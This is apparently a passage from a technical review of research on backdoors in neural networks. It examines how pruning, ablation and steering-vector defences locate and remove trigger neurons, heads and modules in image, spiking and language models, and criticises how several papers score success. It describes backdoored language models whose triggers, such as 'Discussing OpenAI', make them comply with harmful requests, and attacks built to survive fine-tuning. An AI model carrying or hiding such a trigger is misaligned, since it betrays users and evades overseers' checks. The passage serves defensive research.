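| Network | Trigger's neurons | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
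|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly idle on clean inputs | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared with the ordinary task | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Mostly idle on clean inputs | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Shared with the ordinary task | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs | Mostly idle on clean inputs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | Shared with the ordinary task | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

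The road-sign results fit the explanation well. When the trigger was in idle neurons, fine-tuning alone barely helped and pruning made a large difference. Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement when the trigger was in shared neurons, and pruning added little.

The other networks fit this explanation less well. In the original face recogniser, fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely, which should not happen if its neurons were strictly dormant on clean inputs. They were probably active often enough for training to change them. In the speech network with shared neurons, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 52.0%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning brought it to zero, even though pruning is supposed to remove only irrelevant neurons from that network. These results contradict Liu and colleagues' claim that the two defences work equally well when the neurons are shared. The division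 into idle and shared neurons seems to be a matter of degree, and pruning may also help fine-tuning in ways that the explanation leaves out.

Fine-pruning worked well as a repair in these tests and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. It is worse than pruning alone for counting neurons because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network, so the final ASR no longer reflects only the deletions. The 2.0% ASR for speech therefore does not mean that the deleted channels were a removal set.

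Fine-pruning is also less general than it first seemed. Pang and colleagues later tested it against eight attacks. It reduced the ASR of the BadNets attack by 82.9 percentage points, from 93.3%. Three other attacks, which started with an ASR of 96.7% or more, lost only 27 to 38 points. One trains the network to respond to the trigger wherever it appears in the image, another is designed to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning, and the third adjusts the trigger and the network together. Fine-pruning completely disabled an attack that fits the spare-parts picture literally, because it adds a separate trigger-detecting module to the network.

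### A test on spiking networks in 2026

In *Temporal Poisoning* (July 2026), Riaño, Picek and colleagues applied the pruning test to a very different kind of network, built from spiking neurons. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends out a pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold. The networks classified recordings from cameras that register each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate timed event. The trigger changed the timing of these events but not their number at any pixel. Unlike in the earlier attacks, the altered training examples kept their correct labels.

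The researchers pruned the last spiking layer before the output in six cases, one for each combination of two architectures and three datasets. The layer had between 128 and 2,048 neurons. They ranked the neurons by average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings, then deleted about 1% of the layer at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points.

In three of the six cases, the ASR did not change. In the other three, it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 percentage points. Each average comes from three training runs, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points respectively, so differences between runs could explain much of the decline. Where the ASR did not change, the surviving neurons are a sufficient set for that layer, but the test puts no limit on the size of the removal set.

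Riaño and colleagues conclude that the trigger uses neurons that also do ordinary work. They reason that because their attack alters only the training data and never sets weights directly, the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gu and colleagues also planted their backdoors through altered training data, and found neurons that responded only to the trigger. Riaño and colleagues' use of correct labels may matter more. Every example they altered belonged to the target class, so the network could learn the unusual timing as one more feature of that class. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports a similar overlap in language models, where triggers use attention heads that also process ordinary text.

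The test did not include fine-tuning. Riaño and colleagues expect it to restore clean accuracy without removing the backdoor. The 2018 results give some reason to expect otherwise, since fine-tuning on clean data reduced the ASR in all three networks with shared neurons, and reduced it to zero for faces. Spiking networks may behave differently, but the pruning result does not rule out a similar effect.

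Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a direction in a layer's activity is a better unit than the neuron for this backdoor. Riaño and colleagues took the average firing rates in the pruned layer for altered and ordinary training examples of the target class, and found the direction along which the examples varied most. In the convolutional network for handwritten digits, scoring each example by its position along this direction identified all the altered examples and wrongly flagged only 1% of the ordinary ones. The trigger therefore clearly changed the activity of this layer of 2,048 neurons, even though pruning the least active ones had not reduced the ASR at all.

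The method worked this well in only two of the six cases, both with convolutional networks. A direction that reveals the trigger may not be the one through which the trigger changes the answer. To find out, a researcher would have to remove that direction from the layer's activity and measure the ASR again.

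## Counting by pruning the neurons that react most to disturbance

Pruning idle neurons fails when a trigger shares neurons with the ordinary task, so since 2021 researchers have ranked neurons by other signs of a backdoor, such as how easily a small disturbance to them changes the network's answer. Pruning by these rankings often removes backdoors that pruning idle neurons misses, and it deletes far fewer neurons. Each ranking makes its own assumption about how a trigger's neurons differ from the rest, and the count is only as accurate as that assumption.

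### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, changed the weights and bias of every neuron by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that caused the most mistakes on clean images. A neuron that normally computes φ(w·a′ + b) then computes

φ((1 + δ)·w·a′ + (1 + ξ)·b)

Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, which must lie between −ε and ε. If ε is 0.4, the weights and the bias can each change by up to 40%.

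Backdoored networks made more mistakes under this disturbance than a clean network. Most of their mistakes were predictions of the attacker's target class, even though none of the images contained the trigger. Planting the backdoor had also given the target class extra training examples, which might have caused this bias. To check, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, and it resisted the disturbance about as well as an ordinary clean network.

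The hand-built detector h = ReLU(a + b − 1) shows how a disturbance can activate a backdoor. If a clean image contains feature a but not b, the sum is exactly zero and the detector outputs zero. Strengthening the weights by 40% and weakening the bias by 40% raises the sum to 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. With an output weight of 10, the detector then adds 8 points to the target class, which needs slightly more than 3 to win. If the image contains neither feature, the sum rises only from −1 to −0.6, so the output stays at zero. The method therefore assumes that clean inputs contain at least part of what the detector responds to.

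To decide which neurons to prune, Wu and Wang give each one a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. They look for the masks that minimise

α × L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) × max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

where L is the error on clean images and the maximum is over all permitted disturbances. The first term protects clean accuracy, and the second rewards masks that leave the network hard to disturb. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, so the second term counts for more. All masks start at 1. The search alternates between finding a harmful disturbance and adjusting the masks, and after 2,000 rounds it prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

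Because the disturbance affects all neurons at once, this search can detect backup detectors that single deletions miss. If there are three detectors, each with weight 10, deleting one or two barely helps, since the last can still add 8 points. The network becomes hard to disturb only when all three are deleted.

This method prunes a neuron by setting its weights to zero but keeping its bias, so the neuron gives a constant output that may not be zero. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sums and would cancel some of the disturbances. In those networks, Wu and Wang disturb and mask the rescaling parameters instead.

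They ran their main tests on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They count 4,810 neurons in the network, nearly all of them whole channels, and 11 million weights. Choosing 4,810 masks takes much less data than adjusting 11 million weights, and 500 clean images were enough.

The advantage over fine-pruning was clearest for the Blend trigger, a random noise pattern mixed faintly into the whole image. Before any defence, this network had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 94.8%. Wu and Wang averaged five runs of each defence:

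| Clean images available | ASR, fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, fine-pruning | ASR, adversarial pruning | Clean accuracy, adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.95% | 91.3% | 5.7% | 88.1% |
| 500 | 65.4% | 92.4% | 0.5% | 93.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 88.3% | 2.1% | 93.9% |

Across six attacks with 500 images, fine-pruning lowered the ASR by an average of 76 percentage points and adversarial pruning by 96. The two defences rank neurons differently, and adversarial pruning, unlike fine-pruning, could delete neurons in any layer and does no retraining. Retraining alone lowered the Blend ASR to 47% with 500 images and to 0.9% with 5,000, so fine-pruning's success in the last row probably had little to do with which neurons it deleted. The 0.5% after adversarial pruning resulted only from the deletions, so the deleted neurons are a removal set.

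To isolate the effect of the disturbance, Wu and Wang also learned masks without it. They tested both sets of masks on a network with a BadNets trigger, in this case a small checkerboard in the corner. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons made the ASR low with either set, but clean accuracy also dropped sharply when the masks had been learned without the disturbance. The disturbance mainly helped to distinguish the trigger's neurons from those needed for the ordinary task.

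### What other rankings assume

An earlier scanner, ABS (Yingqi Liu and colleagues, 2019), disturbs neurons more directly. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as stimulating a neuron to different levels and observing how the network's output changes. Finding a single neuron that can induce the target class helps locate a backdoor, but it does not measure the backdoor's size. With three detectors of weight 10, each can induce the target class alone, yet the removal set contains all three. A detector of weight 2 would need an output above 1.5 to induce that class alone, but the real trigger raises its output only to 1.

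Zheng and colleagues rank neurons by the sums they compute before the non-linear function. In most neurons, these sums follow roughly the same bell curve for clean and triggered images. In a backdoor neuron, the two curves have clearly different averages. A defender who has no triggered images can still detect the difference, because batch normalisation stores the mean and variance of each neuron's sums from training, when triggered images were present. The score is

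D = ln(s ÷ σ) + (σ² + (μ − M)²) ÷ (2s²) − ½

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and M and s are the stored values. Suppose that a neuron's sums average 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If 10% of the training images had the trigger, the stored mean is 0.5, the stored standard deviation is about 1.8, and D is 0.28. If only 1% had it, D is about 0.01, close to the zero of an unaffected neuron. The score therefore depends on the amount of poisoned data as well as on the neuron. An attacker who edited the weights directly, without training on triggered images, need not change the stored values at all.

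Zheng and colleagues prune neurons that score more than three standard deviations above their layer's average. This reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets trigger from 100% to 1.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. They report the cut-off but not how many neurons exceeded it.

Two other methods begin by making the network forget its ordinary task. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, increase the error on clean images until accuracy falls to chance. They then freeze the damaged weights and try to restore accuracy by adjusting only a mask for each filter. Finally, they return to the original network and prune the filters whose masks fell furthest. They argue that forgetting damages the ordinary neurons but leaves the trigger's neurons largely intact, and that the recovery step then uses the trigger's neurons for the ordinary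 task.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They found that the neurons whose weights change most while the network forgets clean images also change most when it forgets triggered images, so they treat these neurons as the trigger's. They tested their ranking of neurons by weight change against how much each neuron's activation changes when an image gains the trigger. Their ranking matched this measure better than the rankings used in fine-pruning, adversarial pruning and reconstructive pruning did.

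Reconstructive pruning may work for a simpler reason. Li, Lyu and colleagues note that the damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the backdoor's target class. Masks between 0 and 1 can only weaken filters, so an obvious way to restore accuracy is to weaken the filters that push predictions towards that class. This would expose the trigger's filters whether or not forgetting had changed them.

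Magnitude-based pruning targets filters with larger weights than the ordinary task requires. Many training methods shrink weights that do little to reduce the error, so Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, reason that a filter with large weights but little effect on clean accuracy is probably doing something else. The argument depends on the attacker having used such a training method. Li, Jiang and Yi also deleted filters one at a time and found some that mattered to both the trigger and the ordinary task. Counting these filters as part of the backdoor overstates its size.

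### How many neurons the methods prune

The table gives the number of neurons each method removed. Every network started with an ASR of at least 95%, and every ResNet classified CIFAR-10 photographs. "Feature collision" is an attack that makes triggered images resemble ordinary ones inside the network.

| Ranking and source | Network | Trigger | Neurons pruned | ASR afterwards | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
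|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance, Wu and Wang | ResNet-18 | Blend | 233 | 0.5% | 1.4 |
| Disturbance, Li, Lyu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Blend | 42 | 0.5% | 0.8 |
| Disturbance, Li, Lyu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | BadNets | 94 | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| Disturbance, Li, Lyu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Feature collision | 199 | 74.8% | 12.7 |
| Reconstruction, Li, Lyu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Blend | 28 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
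| Reconstruction, Li, Lyu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | BadNets | 41 | 0.2% | 1.2 |
| Reconstruction, Li, Lyu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Feature collision | 155 | 1.8% | 3.7 |
| Magnitude, Li, Jiang and Yi | ResNet-18 | BadNets | 30, fixed in advance | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| Magnitude, Li, Jiang and Yi | ResNet-18 | Blend | 30, fixed in advance | 0.9% | 0.4 |
| Weight change, Lin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet-18 | BadNets | 70% of the weights in the top 15% of neurons | 0%, before retraining | 10.4 |
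| Disturbance, Wu and Wang | Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | BadNets | 2 of 48 channels | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| Disturbance, Wu and Wang | Same digit network | BadNets | 8 of 560 | 0.3% | 0.1 |
| Disturbance, Wu and Wang | Same digit network | BadNets | 150 of 512 in the fully connected layer | 4.4% | 6.9 |
| Disturbance, Wu and Wang | Fully connected network, handwritten digits | BadNets | 560 of 2,000 | 1.9% | 4.2 |

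The count depends on which neurons the method is allowed to prune, most clearly in the digit network. For the same trigger, the method pruned two channels when limited to convolutional channels, eight neurons when it could prune any, and 150 when limited to the fully connected layer. The second search could also have chosen the two channels, so its eight neurons were far from the minimum if an ASR of 0.4% counts as removal. Wu and Wang suggest that a simple trigger mostly uses the early layers, which would make it easier to remove there.

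The first two rows show that the same method can give very different counts for similar backdoors. Both groups applied adversarial pruning to a ResNet-18 with a Blend trigger, using 500 clean images, and reduced the ASR to about 0.5%, but one deleted 233 neurons and the other 42. Li, Lyu and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the training images and tuned each defence's settings for its best result. Lin and colleagues used a predefined image as their blended trigger and a slightly different network, and adversarial pruning left an ASR of 84.9%.

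Deleting more neurons does not always weaken the trigger further. When Wu and Wang searched harder for the worst disturbance, their method deleted 296 neurons instead of 233, but the ASR afterwards was 31.3% instead of 0.5%. With a strong search and a large permitted disturbance, too many neurons look suspicious for the method to pick out the ones that matter to the trigger. Neurons can also be fragile for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, since clean networks make mistakes under disturbance too.

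The stopping rule affects the comparison between triggers. Reconstructive pruning deleted between 28 and 155 neurons for each of twelve attacks, and Li, Lyu and colleagues conclude that complex attacks create more backdoor neurons. But they stopped pruning when clean accuracy had fallen by about two points, so the count also depends on how many neurons could be deleted before accuracy fell that far. The Blend trigger, which covers the whole image, had the smallest count.

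Li, Lyu and colleagues report that the ASR in their BadNets network was still 81% after 23 deletions but had fallen to 0.2% after 41. The smallest removal set that brings the ASR below 1% therefore has at most 41 channels, or less than 1% of the network. At the network's average of about 2,300 weights per channel, that is roughly 94,000 weights.

Li, Lyu and colleagues then pruned only one of the network's four blocks at a time. In each block, deleting 55 to 67 channels was enough to bring the ASR below 10%, although in the first block this also lowered clean accuracy by 20 points. The four sets of deleted channels do not overlap. If adding channels never stops the trigger from working, then by the overlap rule of Hadad and colleagues, any sufficient set must include at least one channel from each of these four, so the trigger needs at least four channels, with at least one in each block.

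### Pruning neurons in language models

Researchers also use these methods on much larger networks. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares its own defence with fine-pruning and adversarial pruning. It applies both pruning methods only to an adapter module, so a count from such a test would cover only that module.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a pruning defence on six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using triggers that made the models comply with harmful requests. Altering only 0.1% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate by more than 95% of its starting value, while the models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. In a model with half a million MLP neurons, 0.1% would be about 500.

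The defender does not know the trigger, so the method first searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. It then compares average activations with and without this string, and selects the neurons whose activations differ by more than a set threshold. Finally, it multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a factor of at least 0 but less than 1, which deletes the neurons only if the factor is 0. The method selects outputs separately from three weight matrices in each MLP layer, including the one that writes to the residual stream, so its "neurons" are not all the same kind of unit.

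The string it finds may not be the planted trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models and found that three similar gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger. They instead produced general-purpose strings that overcome a model's refusals, and analysis of the models' weights suggests that these strings work differently from backdoors. Some of the 0.1% may therefore have more to do with refusal in general than with the trigger.

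The planted backdoors also responded to more than their exact triggers. In one Llama 2 model, the full trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of harmful requests, and the fragment "cussing OpenAI" worked on 70%. As with the Latin trigger in Gaperon, a neuron count for this model applies to the looser rule, and perhaps to a general weakening of refusals.

### Backdoors that partly return

A low ASR after pruning does not prove that the whole backdoor is gone. Lin and colleagues reduced the ASR of four triggers to zero by setting weights to zero, then retrained the networks on clean images to restore accuracy. Although the retraining data contained no triggers, the ASR rose to between 1.7% and 7.6%. When they added a penalty on large gradients during retraining, it rose only to between 1.4% and 2.6%.

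Some of this increase may be ordinary error, because a network without a backdoor also sometimes misclassifies images as the target class. But such errors are unlikely to explain the result for the trigger whose ASR reached 7.6% with ordinary retraining and only 1.7% with the penalty, since clean accuracy was about 91% in both cases. Li, Lyu and colleagues found less consistent results. Retraining after reconstructive pruning raised the ASR of one BadNets network from 0.2% to 3.8%, but lowered that of another, trained with fewer poisoned images, from 5.3% to 4.5%.

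The hand-built network shows how a removal set can miss most of a backdoor. Deleting one of the three detectors, each with weight 1.2, disables the trigger, but the other two still add 2.4 points to the target class's score. If retraining narrows the correct class's lead from 3 points to 2, the trigger works again. A researcher can check for such remnants by measuring how much the trigger still raises the target's score after pruning, even when it no longer changes the answer.

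## Counting attention heads and layers in language models

A language model has few enough attention heads and MLP blocks that researchers can disable each one in turn and check whether the trigger still works. Doing the same for single neurons would take far longer. In only two of the six backdoors tested, about 3% of the heads account for over 90% of the backdoor's success, and even that result depends on how success is defined.

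### Replacing whole modules with their averages

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) starts with transformers that have only 338,000 parameters, three layers, and four heads per layer. The training texts were strings of words without grammar, in which positive words followed positive words and negative words followed negative ones. The backdoor made the model switch to negative words after one particular positive word. A second version of the model also learned a group of neutral words.

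Lamparth and Reuel measured the backdoor by the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words. They then replaced the output of one module at a time (an MLP, or all the attention heads in a layer) with its average over inputs without the trigger.

| Module replaced | Share of negative words, two word groups | Share of negative words, three word groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.23 |
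| Attention, layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| MLP, layer 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing any one of the three MLPs stopped the trigger from working, so each MLP is a removal set by itself. Replacing the first attention module also gave zeros, but these are less informative because the model's output became incoherent. Replacing the second attention module strengthened the backdoor, probably because its heads normally promote positive words. An MLP is also a coarse unit to count, since at the usual ratio of neurons to residual stream width, each one holds about a tenth of this model's parameters.

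The results were less clear-cut in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model from OpenAI with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. A three-word trigger phrase made the model produce toxic text. Lamparth and Reuel define ASR as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the output. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the attention module in any of layers 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.29, and replacing any module after layer 8 had no significant effect.

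No single MLP is a removal set in this model, since an ASR of 0.13 is still well above the rate without the trigger. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 separately lowered the ASR to 0.16 and 0.13, and replacing both lowered it only to 0.12. If D is the fall in ASR, the pair score from the fly simulations is 0 + 0.17 − 0.13 − 0.16 = −0.12. The score is negative because the two effects overlap, as they do for two detectors that must both be present. Removing both MLPs, which contain about 17 million weights or 5% of the model, was not enough, and the remaining ASR of 0.12 must come from other parts of the network.

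Lamparth and Reuel also planted the backdoor while keeping one MLP's weights fixed. This reduced the attack success rate to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether the fixed MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, but ablating the later layers in the original backdoored model made no significant difference. Ablation therefore shows where the backdoor is in one trained network, but not which parts are needed to create it during training.

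### Replacing a module with one or two directions

A module can matter to a backdoor without the backdoor needing all of it. To test this, Lamparth and Reuel replaced whole MLPs with a much simpler function of the residual stream h:

f(h) = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ

Each aᵢ is one of the directions along which the module's output varies most. For each one, the function measures how far the stream points in that direction, multiplies the result by a constant σᵢ, and writes it back in the same direction. The number of directions, r, is the rank of the replacement. Lamparth and Reuel kept r as small as possible and tuned only the constants.

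In the small model with two word groups, one direction was enough to restore the share of negative words to 0.35. With three word groups, two directions restored it to 0.23. Replacing the third MLP in this way did not increase the model's error on its training task, while replacing the first increased it considerably. In the two-group model, 64 coordinates and one constant therefore replaced an MLP with about 33,000 weights.

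Lamparth and Reuel tuned the constants to reproduce these shares, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Even with tuning, replacing each of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 Medium with two directions raised the ASR only from 0.12 to 0.19, compared with the original 0.29. The same kind of replacement in a clean GPT-2 Medium produced an ASR of only 0.03, or 0.06 when they also changed the initial representations of the trigger words. Part of the backdoor may therefore be in those representations, which a count of MLPs leaves out. A few directions are also a short description of the backdoor only if the rest of the network is already given.

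### Ranking attention heads by their effect

Early work on heads examined which tokens they attend to. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) studied text classifiers based on BERT, an older kind of transformer. It selected heads whose attention shifted to the trigger, blocked all information through them, and measured how much accuracy recovered on triggered texts. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that only a small set of heads in a backdoored BERT focus strongly on the trigger. But a head can attend to the trigger without affecting the answer, so attention alone can only identify candidate heads.

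Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, ranked heads by their effect on the output instead. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 from Meta and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, and planted three backdoors in separate copies of each. One makes the model give a news article the wrong category, another makes it answer every request with the same refusal, and the third makes it comply with harmful requests. The method has four steps:

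1. Run the model on 96 prompts with the trigger, and average each head's output at the last position of the prompt.
2. Run it on a prompt without the trigger, replace one head's output with that average, and measure how much more likely the backdoor's response becomes.
3. Average this effect over 1,000 clean prompts and rank the heads by it.
4. Set the outputs of the top n heads to zero, run the model on triggered prompts, and measure the ASR.

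The effect in step 2 is

P(y′ given x, with the head replaced)^(1/k) − P(y′ given x)^(1/k)

where x is the clean prompt, y′ the backdoor's response and k the number of tokens in that response. Taking the kth root gives an average probability per token, so long responses do not score low just because they are long. For a two-token response whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.09, the effect is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. This is much quicker to compute than an ASR, because the model can score a given response in one pass instead of generating it token by token.

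A head can help produce the response without the backdoor depending on it. In Llama 2 with the fixed refusal, one head raised the probability per token by about 0.2, yet deleting the top-ranked head for that backdoor left the ASR at 100%. The ranking also covers only what heads write at the last position. A head that detects the trigger earlier in the prompt, and writes its result there for other heads to read, could rank low even if the backdoor depends on it.

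### How far the 3% figure holds

Yu and colleagues ablated up to 32 heads at once, or 3.1% of Llama 2's 1,024 heads and 4.1% of the Qwen model's 784.

| Model | Backdoor | ASR, no heads ablated | ASR, 16 heads | ASR, 32 heads | Relative fall with 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Wrong category | 100.0% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
| Llama 2 | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 30% |
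| Llama 2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong category | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 31% |

The abstract claims that ablating about 3% of the heads reduces the ASR by over 90%. Only two of the six cases, both in Llama 2, show a reduction that large, and the average reduction is 54%. The claim also appears in the abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version Yu and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026.

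One of the two successes barely qualifies. Every percentage in the wrong-category rows is a multiple of 1/62, which suggests that only 62 of the 256 test prompts counted. That would fit the scoring, which uses only articles from one of four categories. If so, the ASR of 9.7% is six articles out of 62, and with a seventh the ASR would have fallen by less than 90%.

If a backdoor counts as removed once its ASR is below 10%, the table shows that removal takes at most 16 heads for harmful compliance in Llama 2 and at most 32 for the wrong category. The search found no removal set for the other four backdoors. A larger set of heads might work, or the set might also have to include MLPs.

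The intermediate results suggest that the two Llama 2 backdoors also use their heads differently. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, the ASR fell from 75.8% to 60.9% after one head was deleted and to 42.6% after two, so the top heads seem to contribute separately. For the wrong-category backdoor, the ASR was still 95.2% after eight deletions but fell to 29.0% after 16. Backup heads would produce this pattern, although the important heads may simply have ranked between ninth and sixteenth.

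The fixed refusal in Qwen2.5 fits neither pattern. Its ASR rose from 82.4% to 90.6% when the number of ablated heads went from 16 to 32, so some of the extra heads must have been suppressing the refusal.

Yu and colleagues also give no results for deleting 32 random heads, which would show how much of the fall comes from general damage to the model. They do not report how ablation affects ordinary performance either, so none of these counts meets the requirement that the network keep its clean accuracy.

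### Turning the trigger on and off with one vector

Yu and colleagues next summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a single vector. They added it to the residual stream at the last position of a clean prompt, or subtracted it at the last position of a triggered one, one layer at a time. The table gives the result for the best layer in each case.

| Model | Backdoor | ASR on clean prompts, vector added | ASR on triggered prompts | ASR on triggered prompts, vector subtracted |
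|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Wrong category | 48.4% | 100.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 | Fixed refusal | 66.0% | 100.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 | Harmful compliance | 85.2% | 75.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong category | 100.0% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 48.1% | 100.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 26.6% | 78.9% | 55.9% |

Without the vector, the ASR on clean prompts was zero in every case. Vectors made from 32 random heads raised it to at most 6.7% and lowered the ASR on triggered prompts by at most about 10 percentage points, so the choice of heads clearly matters. In most of these models, a single vector at a single position can largely imitate or cancel the trigger.

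Subtracting the 32 heads' vector weakens the backdoor more than ablating the heads does, but it does not show that removing those heads is enough to disable the backdoor. In Qwen2.5 with the fixed refusal, the attack success rate was 90.6% after ablation and 25.0% after subtraction. Ablation removes only what those heads contribute, while subtraction can also cancel similar signals from other heads and from MLPs, and can push the residual stream past its normal state in the opposite direction.

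The vector also contains more than the trigger's signal, because it is the heads' whole average output on triggered prompts. If the heads produce similar output on clean prompts, subtracting the vector removes that too. The difference between the triggered and clean averages would isolate the trigger's signal better. Adding the vector to a clean prompt bypasses the parts that recognise the trigger, so the experiment puts no limit on how many of those parts there are.

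### What happens when the score requires a good answer

Yu and colleagues count the fixed-refusal attack as successful only if the response contains the exact words "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model that still apologises and refuses, but in slightly different words, therefore counts as repaired.

In May 2026, an independent replication tested how much this matters. The researcher planted the fixed refusal in the same two models and obtained broadly similar attack success rates, including on prompts outside the training data. A language model then sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. On 280 answers that the researcher also sorted by hand, the language model was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 96.1% for the researcher.

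In Llama 2, ablating 32 heads seemed to remove the refusal in about 30% of cases, but the figure fell to about 1% when the researcher counted every kind of refusal. In 58 of 256 answers, the model had only switched to some version of "We are sorry". In Qwen2.5, ablation restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

For the vector, the researcher calculated a behavioural attack success rate:

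1 − (share of good answers with the trigger, after the intervention) ÷ (share of good answers without the trigger, before it)

Without the trigger, 65.6% of Llama 2's answers were good. With the trigger present and the vector subtracted, 30.5% were good, so the behavioural rate was 1 − 30.5/65.6, or 54%. By this measure, subtracting the vector removed 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with 95% by the original score. In Qwen2.5, the estimate fell from 75% to 28%.

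Using the original score, ASR, to locate the backdoor would also have led to the wrong layer. In Llama 2, ASR was lowest when the researcher subtracted the vector at layer 20, but the intervention there mostly changed the wording, and 69.5% of the answers were the same shortened refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, so the 46% success rate at layer 11 would be only about 5% at layer 20.

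In both models, every ablation that weakened the backdoor also harmed answers to prompts without the trigger. In Qwen2.5, these answers got worse once two heads were removed, but the ASR began to fall only at four. The model gave more wrong answers and started to refuse harmless requests. In Llama 2, only the largest ablation affected the backdoor, and it also damaged ordinary answers.

The replication covered only the fixed refusal, so it does not directly test the two cases in which the ASR fell by 90% or more. The scoring rules for those two cases have other weaknesses. For the wrong category, any answer except the attacker's category counts as a repair, even if it is wrong or nonsense. For harmful compliance, an answer counts as a success for the attacker if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. Nonsense would therefore count as a successful attack, while a model that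 refused everything would seem fully repaired. The 3.5% for Llama 2 means that the model refused nearly all harmful requests after the ablation, but it may also have refused harmless ones.

### Large effects from single heads

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that disabling one head in the most important layer lowered the attack success rate by an average of 40%. They disabled the head by making it attend equally to every token so far, so it still passed on information but no longer selected any of it. They used Qwen2.5 with the trigger "Current year 2024", which made the model put "Aha" in front of its answers. Yu and colleagues used almost the same trigger phrase in the same base model, but with a different response, and found that deleting their top-ranked head had no effect.

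The reduction was nearly the same for every head in the layer, ranging from 39.8% to 43.2%. If only a few heads carried the trigger, disabling the others should have made little difference. Perhaps the backdoor needs all of them, or perhaps this kind of ablation disrupts the whole layer, because the ablated head writes an unusual mixture of all the earlier tokens into the residual stream instead of writing nothing.

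Results from a second model, backdoored to comply with harmful requests, strengthen the suspicion of general damage. Disabling a single head lowered the ASR by an average of 97% in layers 5 and 11, and by an average of 19% to 28% in layers 4, 6 and 7, which were not among the important layers. Taken at face value, the 97% figure means that almost any head in layers 5 and 11 would be a removal set by itself, and that a sufficient set would have to include nearly all 64 heads in those layers. Without clean accuracy for the same ablations, it is hard to tell a backdoor that depends on 64 heads from a model that has stopped working properly.

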